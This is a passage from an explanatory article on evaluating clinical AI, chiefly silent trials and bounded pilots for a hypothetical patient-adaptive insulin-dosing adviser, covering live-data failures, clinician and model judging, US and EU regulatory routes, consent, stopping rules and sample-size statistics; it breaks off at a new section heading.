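Hospitals often build silent trials out of scripts written for a single product. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a reusable system for AI that reads pathology slides. STEP searches the hospital's systems at regular intervals for eligible slides, submits each one to the model and saves the result with the model's version. Successive searches cover overlapping periods, and the software skips any slide that the same version has already processed. If the model crashes or returns an invalid result, STEP can record a failure, so the case stays in the count. Researchers can attach information that arrives later, such as a genetic test result in a trial of a cancer model.

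A team can use these records to work out what share of eligible cases the system found, how often it failed and how long each result took. Three institutions, two in New York and one in Munich, have used STEP to run EAGLE, a model that uses an ordinary slide to predict whether a lung tumour has mutations in the EGFR gene. Campanella and colleagues present this as evidence that STEP works with different hospitals' computers, not that EAGLE is safe or helps patients.

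During a silent run, the insulin adviser needs to record when each input arrived and what dose the doctor chose, as well as its usual recommendations and learned settings. For an agent that picks its own steps, Xu and colleagues would also record which capabilities it would have used, where it would have called a clinician and how often its proposed pathway differed from the clinicians' decisions.

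### What live data reveal

Missing data can reverse the ranking of two models. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compared two models for forecasting how many surgical patients at a London hospital trust would need intensive care. One used 31 routine items, such as laboratory results and the type of operation. The other used 38, including information from the forms that staff complete before surgery. The larger model did slightly better on past records, but in three weeks of silent running the smaller one forecast bed demand better at all three sites. The forms were 85–95% complete in the past records but only 45–55% complete when the forecasts were made.

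*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse failure, in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The model's AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but adding age and the affected side to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, and many of the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. Because they had used the first silent trial to make the repair, they ran a second one on new patients, and the retrained model reached 0.91.

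Other problems develop slowly. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. Prostate scans, for example, rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training years to 5%. A three-week test would probably have missed this trend.

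A correct recommendation can also arrive too late. The adviser has to recommend a dose before the patient injects. If the patient injects at 9 p.m. and the glucose meter uploads its readings at 11, the log should count that evening's recommendation as missing, even if the dose was right. Live patients also have more unusual circumstances than those in a research dataset. Hunter and colleagues could exclude 56 past operations with incomplete records, but a live system has to handle the patient who works nights and injects in the morning.

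AI agents can also be unstable, giving different answers when rerun on the same case. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of real events it finds with the share of its findings that are right. On 263 past notes, it scored 0.92 when the less certain stages ran three times and a further agent settled disagreements, but 0.78 when each stage ran once. In three months of silent running on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. Those scores also cover details such as severity, so they are not strictly comparable with the 0.92, but Gallifant and colleagues report a decline and attribute it to changes in patients and in how clinicians write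 notes. As with past records, the maker can rerun a sample of each day's cases to measure how much the answers vary between runs.

Silent runs have no standard length. The London one included only 81 intensive-care admissions, too few for confidence intervals on the bed forecasts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run at a London children's hospital, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts length of stay. The model in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs every morning in Amsterdam and estimates each outpatient's risk of unplanned hospitalisation or death within two years, so its developers will need two years to learn how the first patients fared. The adviser's effects can be measured sooner because glucose responds within days. A two-month silent run would cover 20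 decisions per patient, but not a full year of holidays and winter infections.

Campanella and colleagues report that a recent scoping review, which maps the research on a subject, found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) explains that the review, led by the university's researchers, found that teams varied hugely in how they ran these trials and what they measured. Some chose measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinic. No formal guidelines exist yet, but Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is writing some. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), its members argue for testing AI locally. Until such guidelines exist, saying that a product has passed a silent trial means little unless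 the maker also states what it measured and what would have counted as failing.

### An adviser that cannot learn from its own advice

Campanella and colleagues define a silent trial as a test of a system that does not change during the trial. An adviser that learns from each patient does not fit this definition, and during a silent trial it learns from the doctor's doses instead of its own.

Suppose, as a simplification, that every unit of basal insulin lowers a patient's fasting glucose by the same amount:

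G = G₀ − s × d

Here G is fasting glucose, G₀ is what it would be without the insulin, d is the daily dose and s is the fall per unit. The doctor keeps the patient on 14 units, and glucose stays at about 150 mg/dL. The target is 110. To choose the right dose the adviser has to know s, but very different patients would produce exactly these readings:

| Fall per unit (s) | Glucose without insulin (G₀) | Glucose on 14 units | Glucose on 16 units | Dose that reaches 110 |
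|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 150 | 130 | 18 units |
| 5 | 220 | 150 | 140 | 22 units |
| 2 | 178 | 150 | 146 | 34 units |

A live adviser would try 16 units and, a few days later, could tell these patients apart by whether the reading was near 130, 140 or 146. A silent adviser keeps receiving readings of 150, so running it for longer adds no new information.

The recommended doses may even keep rising. If the software builds on its own previous recommendation, it goes from 14 units to 16, detects no change in glucose, and goes to 18. In less than six weeks it reaches the 40-unit cap for an 80 kg patient. Control engineers call a similar build-up *windup*. The log would make the software look reckless, although it might have stopped at 18 units in live use.

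The doctor's own dose changes provide some information, but it can be misleading. For example, a patient starts steroids, glucose climbs from 150 to 200 mg/dL, and the doctor raises the insulin dose from 14 units to 20, which brings glucose down to 180. Without the steroid prescription, the data show six more units of insulin alongside a 30 mg/dL rise in glucose, so a model might estimate that insulin hardly works in this patient. A live adviser could make the same mistake, but its log would at least contain the reason for every dose change.

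The maker can avoid windup by judging only the next recommendation. At each decision the software starts from the dose the patient really takes, and reviewers consider whether one step from there is sensible. This does not show where the dose would end up if the patient followed every recommendation. When the doctor chooses the same dose as the software, the next readings show how the patient responds to it. But doctors and software probably agree most often about straightforward patients, so these cases are not typical. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that is correlated with the one that matters, and recommends using off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials.

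Another remedy is to give the recommended doses to a simulation of each patient. Researchers would have to fit the simulation to the same uninformative readings, so they wouldn't know s either. But they can simulate all three patients in the table and require a safe result for each. The first patient's glucose would fall to 50 on 24 units, so the adviser passes only if it reacts to the steep fall and stops well short of 24 units.

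The maker can also switch learning off and run several fixed configurations side by side. This gives clean evidence about the data, the timing and those configurations, but none about the learning.

A sensible silent run would probably use frozen copies to make the recommendations that clinicians judge, while another copy learns in the background to test whether messy live data can break it. The maker should delete what that copy has learned before a pilot, because the doctor's treatment shaped it. The fallback also needs separate testing, because in a silent run only lows that occur on the doctor's doses trigger it, and the lows that matter most are those the adviser would cause.

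### Conversations with trained actors

During silent running, an adviser that talks to patients misses the glucose response and also cannot ask questions, such as whether someone has skipped dinner. Standardised patients, the trained actors medical schools use to examine students, can answer such questions. Each actor has a script that lists what to volunteer and what to reveal only if asked.

Actors playing patients can test how an adviser behaves in a real conversation, with interruptions and vague answers. In one script, a man reports a glucose of 180 and wants a higher dose. He started steroids on Monday but mentions them only if the adviser asks about new medicines. In another, a woman says she is sweating, then that her hands are shaking, and by her sixth message she can't remember whether she has injected. The FDA's proposed benchmarks already cover much of the same behaviour. Innolitics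 reports that they include how quickly a device escalates as a situation develops, whether it reassures people too readily and whether it resists emotional manipulation.

The maker should write the scoring sheet before the first session. If the adviser raises the dose without asking about steroids, or leaves the confused woman without help, it fails the session however well it did otherwise. Lesser points, such as plain wording, can earn partial credit. The scorer also notes the message at which the adviser called for help. Some actors should play patients with nothing wrong with them, so that an adviser that sends everyone to hospital loses points.

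For a patient-adaptive system, the actors should repeat each script with copies that have learned different things, such as copies that have settled on doses of 12, 24 and 36 units. The copies may recommend different doses, but they must all respond to a dangerous low in the same way.

Sessions with actors are slow, and sixty sessions without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 5%. Actors also don't have low blood sugar, and a patient who does may stop replying. Virtual patients could hold thousands of conversations, and the FDA is considering them for automated testing. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency is also asking how makers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. It seems reasonable to use virtual patients to test a wide range of situations and save the actors for the most dangerous ones.

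### Judging an answer when several are right

For many patients, 14, 16 and 18 units are all defensible on a given evening. If the maker scored the adviser by how often it matched the doctor, the adviser would lose points for good doses that differed from the doctor's and gain points for copying bad ones. Clinician adjudication avoids this by having reviewers study the case and write down the range of doses they would accept before they see any proposed dose. They are then shown the adviser's dose, the doctor's dose and sometimes a deliberately dangerous one, in random order and in the same format. Because reviewers do not know where each dose came from, they cannot judge the adviser's more leniently or more harshly. The dangerous doses show whether they are paying attention.

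Reviewers can also compare the adviser's doses with the doctor's. If they accept 93% of the doctor's doses and 95% of the adviser's, the adviser has done about as well as ordinary practice by that standard, though both would fail if the pass mark were 99%. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA's paper raises the question of whether generalists or specialists should serve as the reference. For an adviser meant for family practices, diabetes specialists could judge the doses, and family doctors' doses could serve as the comparison.

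Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could supply independent judges. It is an open question how many cases these judges need to assess. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistics to be the main difficulty.

Reviewers also disagree with one another, and simple percentages make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each call 95% of doses safe. Even if they picked at random, they would agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

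α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agree on 92% of cases, alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.095, or only about 0.16. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

High agreement does not prove that the reviewers are right. Gallifant and colleagues had 17 research staff assess side effects in 20 notes, sometimes with the AI's suggestions and sometimes without. For the severity of current side effects, alpha was 0.22 to 0.51 without the AI, depending on the set of notes, and 0.82 to 0.85 with it. The overall accuracy of the severity grades did not change significantly, though the staff got somewhat more notes completely right (an odds ratio of 1.45). Their agreement improved far more than their accuracy, presumably because they had all seen the same suggestions. This is a good reason for reviewers to commit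 to a dose range before they see the adviser's dose. If alpha is still low, the maker should first check whether the instructions were vague. If they were clear, the disagreement is a finding about the medicine and should not be averaged away.

### When a language model may judge

Clinicians cannot read every conversation, so makers would like language models to do part of the judging. The FDA's paper would require any judge to be independent. Innolitics also wants a model that judges to be qualified for the clinical field and validated on a subsample that people have judged. For example, people might annotate 1,000 of 10,000 reports, and a model trained on their answers would judge the rest. In an earlier proposal to the FDA, Innolitics also suggested that engineers and radiologists audit the model against acceptance rates above 95%, with a second model checking the first.

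A 95% rate is too weak when errors are rare. If one output in 5,000 is unsafe, a subsample of 1,000 will most likely contain none. A judge that approved everything would almost always agree with the clinicians but catch no unsafe outputs. The maker therefore has to plant unsafe outputs. If the judge catches all of 300 varied examples, its miss rate for similar errors is probably below 1%. The examples should include both absurd doses and subtle errors, such as advice to "take a bit extra" after a large meal.

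The judge should also run on a different foundation model from the adviser, since two copies of the same model may misread a sentence in the same way. The maker also has to keep the judge's version fixed, or a change in the score could come from either the judge or the adviser. Even then, the safest arrangement is for the judge to screen every output and for clinicians to review all those it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

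### What a passed gate permits

If the adviser meets its criteria, the maker may ask a hospital and its ethics committee to approve a bounded pilot, but it may not sell the adviser or skip the pilot. Xu and colleagues state that a successful silent phase does not by itself justify live use. They want every step to have criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to roll back, and a written list of unresolved risks.

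EAGLE, a pathology model, performed well in a silent trial, but the trial did not show whether it would reduce testing in practice. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the developers first chose two cut-off scores using earlier patients. A laboratory could skip a rapid genetic test, which uses up scarce tissue, if the model's score fell below the lower cut-off or above the upper one. They then ran the model silently on samples from the original tumour site and obtained an AUC of 0.890, close to the 0.896 from the earlier patients. They calculated that the model could reduce rapid tests by up to 43%, but this assumes that pathologists would act on the scores, and nobody skipped a test during the silent trial.

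The result also may not carry over to other hospitals. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.83 for EAGLE in 1,759 patients at another cancer centre. Only about 60% of the samples came from the original tumour site, and EAGLE performs worse on tumours that have spread, which may account for part of the gap. The patients' ancestry may be another factor, as the study's title suggests.

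The insulin adviser would enter its pilot with more unknowns than EAGLE, which does not learn. A patient may inject 14 units when the screen shows 16, or stop measuring glucose once the software seems to be controlling it well. The adviser's personal model would also learn for the first time from the effects of doses the software had recommended.

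## Designing a bounded pilot with real patients

In a bounded pilot, patients follow the software's advice for the first time, so a wrong dose can harm them. The maker has to set the pilot's limits before the first patient joins. The maker also needs legal permission to run the pilot, since no regulator has authorised the software for sale.

### Legal permission in the United States and Europe

In the US, a company normally may not supply a device that the FDA has not authorised. An *investigational device exemption* (IDE) lets it do so for a clinical study. Part 812 of the federal device regulations sets the conditions, which depend on whether the device poses a *significant risk*, meaning broadly that it could seriously harm participants' health, safety or welfare.

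For a significant-risk device, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the study) needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee. The FDA has 30 days to object. For other devices, the ethics committee's approval is usually enough, though the sponsor must still obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records. The sponsor judges the risk first, the ethics committee can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision.

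The patient version of the adviser almost certainly poses a significant risk, because severe low blood glucose can cause seizures, coma or death. A maker could argue that the clinician version does not, but only with evidence that doctors check its estimates.

An *early feasibility study* is a small study, run under an IDE, of a device whose design is not yet final. It usually starts with fewer than ten patients. The FDA accepts less laboratory evidence than usual in return for extra safeguards, and the sponsor can change the design as it learns. This kind of study would suit an adviser whose maker expects to rewrite the learning rule after seeing the first patients' results. It is less useful for an adviser that has already passed replay, simulation and silent running.

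Under an IDE, the sponsor needs FDA approval for significant changes to the device and must report smaller ones within five working days. If every nightly update of a personal model counted as a change, 60 patients would generate 5,400 changes in 90 days. The maker should therefore define the investigational device as the learning procedure and its envelope, and get the FDA to agree that updates inside the envelope are part of the device.

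In the EU, the sponsor of a clinical investigation must apply to the authorities of each country involved and obtain a favourable ethics review. For a class III device, the national authority must authorise the study, and has 45 days after validating the application to decide, or 65 if it consults experts. For non-invasive class IIb software, the study can generally begin once the authority has validated the application, unless national law is stricter. The adviser could fall into either class, so the maker should establish which one applies before planning a start date. A substantial change to the study normally requires a further 38-day wait.

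Regulatory sandboxes are schemes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them, but a company in a sandbox must still follow device law and remains liable for injuries. An EU sandbox, like Britain's AI Airlock, is mainly a place to get advice. American states can waive their own laws, as Utah has done for a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, but they cannot waive federal device law.

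### TEMPO, the FDA's pilot for digital devices

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), a notice of 8 December, invites makers of some digital products to ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while patients use their devices. These can include premarket authorisation, the IDE rules, and even the rules on informed consent and ethics review. TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and pays for managing chronic disease according to measured results.

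The maker must be based in the US, and its device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. Eligible conditions include diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It may ask applicants for safety data, a plan for reducing risks and collecting results, and a schedule of interim reports, for example every six months.

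Makers in TEMPO must still apply for ordinary authorisation later, and taking part does not guarantee that the FDA will grant it. According to the FDA's question-and-answer page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a concept that is not fully developed may not be a good candidate, and TEMPO does not cover use outside ACCESS.

TEMPO has started slowly. The FDA announced the first participant, Dexcom, on 22 July 2026, and does not appear to have named a second by early December. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program monitors patients' metabolism and nutrition, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for diabetes, but does not set insulin doses. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency has not yet evaluated whether the program is effective for these purposes. In September, Landi (2026) reported in *CMS extends ACCESS model to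 more chronic conditions* that ACCESS itself is expanding.

The insulin adviser probably could not join TEMPO. Diabetes is on the list, but the FDA excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, and it describes that risk in almost the same words as the IDE rules, so a device that needs a full IDE would seem too risky. The boundary is uncertain. *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out before the first selection that the FDA had not defined the threshold for serious risk or how much earlier evidence it wants.

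TEMPO would also be a poor fit for insulin. Six months is too long to wait for a report of dangerously low glucose, and paying for lower glucose could encourage higher doses unless the payment also depends on avoiding dangerous lows.

### Ethics review and consent

An ethics committee has to decide whether the expected benefits justify the risks, whether the sponsor has reduced those risks as far as is reasonable, and whether patient selection is fair. The adviser's average performance is not enough to judge this, so the committee should also see the envelope, the worst configuration that appeared in simulation, and the fallback for a patient who has a low at 3 a.m.

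US consent forms must already describe the experimental procedures, the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. Where it matters, they must also mention risks that nobody can foresee, reasons why the investigator might end someone's participation, and the duty to report new findings that could change a participant's mind. All of these apply to software that changes during the study. A sentence such as "the software may be updated" does not give patients much to consent to. The adviser's form could be more specific:

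- The software learns from your readings. Its advice may change from week to week and may differ from what another patient gets.
- It cannot raise your dose by more than 2 units every three days. A dose within its limits can still make your glucose dangerously low.
- A doctor will approve every dose at first. If we later want the software to advise you directly, we will ask you again, and you can say no.
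- You may stop at any time. Your clinic will then take over your dosing, and we will keep the data we have collected so far.

It is worth asking patients for consent again before the software gets more autonomy, because after a month they know much better what following its advice is like. Ordinary learning within the limits needs no new consent. If the maker changes the learning rule, widens the limits or adds a source of data, the ethics committee should decide whether to ask every participant again.

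Doctors may need to give consent too. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) present DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting small, live studies. The experts who wrote it agreed that a system's users are study participants, because researchers collect data about them, such as their reasons for rejecting advice.

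### Who takes part, how many and for how long

The adviser's pilot could admit adults with type 2 diabetes who are about to start basal insulin. It could exclude people who are pregnant, have severe kidney disease, take steroids or have had low blood sugar so severe that they needed another person's help. These exclusions lower the risk, but the pilot would provide no evidence about those groups. The maker would have to exclude them from the adviser's intended use or admit them to a later study.

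Even an uneventful pilot leaves considerable doubt about rare harms. If none of n patients has a serious event, the pilot rules out only a risk above about 3/n, by the same rule used earlier for test cases (the *rule of three*).

| Patients without a severe low | Risk the pilot cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

These risks apply to the length of the pilot, not to a full year. Sixty patients followed for 90 days add up to about 15 patient-years, so the yearly rate could still be 0.2 severe lows per patient (3/15). Most people with type 2 diabetes on basal insulin have fewer than that. A pilot of this size can therefore show that the adviser is very dangerous, but not that it is as safe as ordinary care.

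With a decision every three days, 60 patients receive 1,800 recommendations in 90 days. Like repeated test cases from one patient, these doses are not independent, and statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of doses per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two doses in the same patient. With 30 doses per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 1,800 doses provide about as much information as 265 independent ones (1,800/6.8). If none of the 1,800 doses is unsafe, the maker can rule out an unsafe rate above roughly 1.1%, compared with 0.17% if the doses were independent.

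Following the same 60 patients for 180 days would raise the equivalent number of independent doses from 265 to only about 281. Following 120 patients for 90 days would raise it to about 529. However long the study runs, 60 patients can never provide more information than 300 independent doses would (60/0.2).

The pilot still has to last long enough for the adviser to finish adapting. An 80 kg patient who starts on 10 units and ends at the 40-unit cap needs 15 increases, which take at least 45 days. A 90-day pilot would leave about another 45 days to observe the patient on the settled dose.

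Patients should join in stages. If five people complete their first month before the next 15 join, an obvious fault will reach five patients instead of 60. A safety board with no stake in the product can examine the results before each new group joins.

### What the software may do and what a doctor approves

In the pilot, the adviser may recommend a dose of basal insulin and do nothing else. It may not change other drugs or tell a patient to skip an appointment. The maker can start with narrower limits than it plans to use later, for example a cap of 0.3 units per kilogram instead of 0.5 for the first 20 patients. A doctor would set the dose for anyone who needs more.

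At first, a doctor approves every dose. For 20 patients over 90 days, that means 600 approvals, or 20 hours of work at two minutes each. If the doctor has not answered by bedtime, the patient could repeat the previous dose, or call the clinic instead if they have had low blood sugar.

Doctors who have approved 200 sensible doses may stop looking closely at the next one. In a random sample of cases, they can write down their own dose before seeing the adviser's, which shows whether they are still judging for themselves. The study team also needs to record how often patients take a different dose from the one on the screen.

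Xu and colleagues treat autonomy as a permission that people can revoke, not a permanent property of a model. The adviser's maker therefore writes down the conditions for reducing supervision and for restoring it. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* describes a similarly gradual approach. The software, which outlines anatomy during pituitary operations, was used first as a training tool. Future versions would support decisions during surgery only if they met benchmarks for accuracy and consistency.

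The maker might let the adviser give doses directly to patients once doctors have rejected fewer than 1% of the first 600. But with the same correlation of 0.2, those 600 doses from 20 patients provide only as much information as about 88 independent doses. Even if doctors reject none, the true rate of unsafe doses could be above 3%. The decision must therefore rest largely on the earlier evidence layers, on close monitoring and on how quickly doctors can resume supervision.

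Giving the adviser more autonomy only for patients whose doses have gone smoothly protects the other patients, but it leaves the easiest patients in the unsupervised group. Their results will look better than the adviser's results across all patients.

### When to stop

The adviser can be paused for one patient without ending the study. A doctor should take over dosing after any of these events: a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, three days without data, vomiting or a new steroid prescription. The doctor then decides whether the adviser may resume. A severe low or a confirmed reading below 54 mg/dL should permanently end that patient's use of the adviser. Glucose sensor readings need confirmation because sleeping on the sensor can produce a false low.

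Participants could wear a glucose sensor with its alarms on, even if the adviser does not use the data. The sensor would detect night-time lows that a morning finger-prick misses, and nobody could justify hiding a dangerous low from the patient. However, the alarms may wake some patients in time to avoid a severe low, so the pilot may underestimate the risk for people who use the adviser without a sensor.

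The maker needs to set a fixed number of events that ends the whole study. The following table shows how two possible rules would work in a pilot of 60 patients.

| True risk of a severe low in 90 days | Chance of stopping if two patients have one | Chance of stopping if three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 81% | 58% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |

Stopping at the second event seems right for a first pilot. It would wrongly end about one in eight studies of an adviser whose risk is 1%, but the maker could investigate and start again. Waiting for a third event would let four in ten studies of an adviser with a 5% risk run to the end.

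Some events should halt the study even if nobody is hurt. One dose outside the envelope is enough, because the fixed code should make it impossible. US rules give investigators up to ten working days to report an unexpected harm from the device, but an adviser could make the same mistake in another patient that evening. The study therefore needs a team that can suspend all copies within an hour.

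### Finding out whether adaptation helps

Patients may do well because of regular contact with the clinic, or insulin itself, rather than the personal model. The most direct way to test whether the model helps is to randomise patients between the adaptive adviser and a fixed version that uses one common formula. Both groups should have the same limits, reminders and support.

Testing whether personal dosing works better than a good formula takes more patients than a pilot can enroll. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, might vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability would then take about 175 patients in each group. With 30 in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more, and personal dosing is likely to add less than that to a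 good formula. Vasey and colleagues regard a comparison group as optional in early studies, partly because small comparisons can rarely show whether a treatment is effective.

A *micro-randomised* trial repeatedly assigns the same person at random to one of two options. This design suits treatments that have a quick and brief effect, such as a message encouraging someone to take a walk. It suits basal insulin less well, because a dose from three days ago may still affect today's glucose.

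An *N-of-1* trial uses longer periods in a single patient. The patient might take the adaptive dose for two weeks and the fixed formula's dose for two weeks, in random order, and then repeat the pair. Researchers would ignore the first few days of each period, while the earlier insulin wears off. If there were no real difference between the doses, the adaptive dose would still come out ahead in all of three pairs with probability 1/8, and in all of five pairs with probability 1/32. However, five pairs take 20 weeks, and the patient's diabetes may change in that time. The protocol also has to state whether the personal model continues to update during the fixed-formula periods.

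An algorithm can also seem to have adapted to people when it has only reacted to noise. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this with data from HeartSteps, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. Five times a day, its algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion to be active, and it learned separately for each user from the steps they took in the next 30 minutes. It always kept the probability of sending between 20% and 80%, so both options continued to occur. The test has four steps:

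1. For each user, calculate how often the algorithm predicted that a message would help. A share of at least 90% or at most 10% looks like personalisation.
2. Fit a model of the user's step counts, then set the effect of messages in that model to zero.
3. Rerun the algorithm 500 times on this artificial user, with new random choices about when to send messages.
4. Compare the real result with the 500 results from a world in which there was nothing to learn.

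The algorithm appeared to personalise for 18 of the 63 users with enough data. About 20% of the simulated trials gave a more extreme count, so the 18 could easily be due to chance. But for 17 of the 18, the algorithm predicted that messages helped, and none of the 500 simulated trials produced that many such users. Looking at each user separately, Ghosh and colleagues found that chance was an unlikely explanation for 13 of the 18.

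They also tested which facts about a user had affected the algorithm's choices. The algorithm appeared to have learned to respond to how much a user's activity had varied over the past week. There was no sign that it had learned to respond to how much a user used the app, although the designers had expected that to matter.

These results show that the algorithm learned something, but not that users walked more than they would have on a fixed schedule. If messages help nearly everyone, a rule that always sends them might do just as well. The comparison also depends on the model of step counts being roughly right.

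The insulin adviser needs a different simulation, because insulin always has some effect. The maker could simulate patients whose glucose always falls by the same amount per unit, say 5 mg/dL, and rerun the adviser with the same amount of noise in the readings. If the adviser's estimate of each person's response has a standard error of 2, the estimates will mostly range from 1 to 9 even though everyone responds identically. The maker can conclude that the adviser has found real differences between patients only if the estimates for real patients are clearly more spread out than that. Ghosh and colleagues designed their test for algorithms that choose partly at random, so for an adviser without random choices the simulation would have to vary the readings instead.

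### When to freeze the algorithm

In a trial meant to support approval, the maker should freeze every part of the system that patients have in common, including the starting model, the learning rule, the limits and the version of any language model. Otherwise, patients who join in June would test a different product from those who joined in January. Each patient's personal model should keep learning, because otherwise the trial would test only the shared starting model.

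The maker could also test a simpler product by freezing each personal model after 30 days. To find out whether further learning is worth its risk, the maker can randomise patients on day 30 to either a frozen model or one that continues to adapt. If both groups do equally well, the frozen version is the better product because it is easier to test and more predictable for doctors.

Changes to the shared software are more acceptable in an early pilot than in a comparative trial, though the DECIDE-AI experts disagreed on this point. Changes not planned in the protocol make a comparative trial's results hard to interpret, but improving a system during a small early study can produce a better version for the trial that follows. Whenever a change could affect doses, the maker should restart the count of patients. If it corrects the learning rule after 25 of the 60 patients, the remaining 35 can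 rule out only a risk above about 9%.

### Reporting the pilot

DECIDE-AI has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two related checklists for larger trials, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the report of the results. Vasey and colleagues stress that following DECIDE-AI does not prove that a study was well designed.

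Under DECIDE-AI, researchers report how they identified errors and harm, how often users disagreed with the system and why, and how users' performance changed with practice. They also list every change to the system during the study, with its date, reason and any effect on the results. For the adviser, this list should contain changes to the shared software, and the thousands of personal updates should go in a data file.

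Researchers often leave out this kind of information. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) checked 19 early studies of AI for this eye disease. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the checklist's general items but only 30.3% of its AI-specific ones. About half were published before the checklist, so the comparison is a little harsh, but readers still don't have the details.

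### A one-page protocol for the insulin adviser

As before, the numbers are only examples.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the patient version safe and practical enough to enter a randomised trial? |
| Legal basis | An IDE for a significant-risk device, and approval from an ethics committee |
| Patients | 60 adults with type 2 diabetes who are starting basal insulin. No pregnancy, severe kidney disease, steroids or earlier severe low |
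| Order of entry | Five patients, then 15, then 40, with a safety board's review before each new group |
| Duration | 90 days and 30 dose decisions per patient |
| Permitted action | Recommend a basal dose within the envelope, with a cap of 0.3 units per kilogram for the first 20 patients |
| Approval | A doctor approves every dose for the first 20 patients. For the other 40, a doctor does so for 30 days, and the adviser then advises them directly |
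| Conditions for direct advice | Doctors rejected fewer than 1% of the first 600 doses and considered none of them dangerous, no patient had a severe low, and the patient consents again |
| Monitoring | A glucose sensor with alarms, and a clinician on call day and night |
| Pause for one patient | A reading below 70 mg/dL, three days without data, vomiting or new steroids |
| End for one patient | A severe low, a confirmed reading below 54 mg/dL or the patient's own wish |
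| Pause for the study | One severe low, or any dose outside the envelope |
| End of the study | Severe lows in two patients, or the safety board's decision |
| Frozen parts | The starting model, learning rule and limits. Personal models keep learning |
| Analysis | If there are no severe lows, report an upper limit of 5% for all 60 patients and 7.5% for the 40 who received direct advice. Correct all counts of doses for repeated measurements, and test whether the learned differences between patients exceed chance |
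| Report | The DECIDE-AI checklist, a list of software changes and a file of every configuration |

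## What pilots and trials of patient-adaptive systems have found

Most studies of clinical AI stop well short of letting software change a patient's treatment by itself. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used language models to find and sort 8,532 AI-related studies in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, through April 2026.

| Stage | Studies | Share of all 8,532 |
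|---|---|---|
| Tests on past data | 3,259 | 38% |
| Silent running | 1,802 | 21% |
| Trials of decision support in live care | 3,368 | 39% |
| Semi-autonomous or closed-loop treatment | 184 | 2% |

The four counts add up to 81 more than the total, so the shares are approximate. The silent category is probably too broad, since the scoping review led by Adelaide University found only 75 silent evaluations. Many registered studies go unpublished, but a 24-fold gap suggests that Rokach's category also includes ordinary observational research.

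Of the 184 semi-autonomous studies, 125 concern glucose control. Rokach points out that closed-loop systems have started to become established where the software can measure the effect of its last action through a stable signal, such as glucose, blood pressure or depth of anaesthesia. In one registered trial, which goes further than the rest, reinforcement learning software controls a sedative during surgical abortions without an anaesthesiologist involved in dosing decisions, and the researchers compare it with experienced anaesthesiologists.

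The 8,532 studies have a median enrolment of 193 people, and 35% enrol fewer than 100, so even a study with no serious events often can't rule out a 3% risk of them.

### The iLet trial

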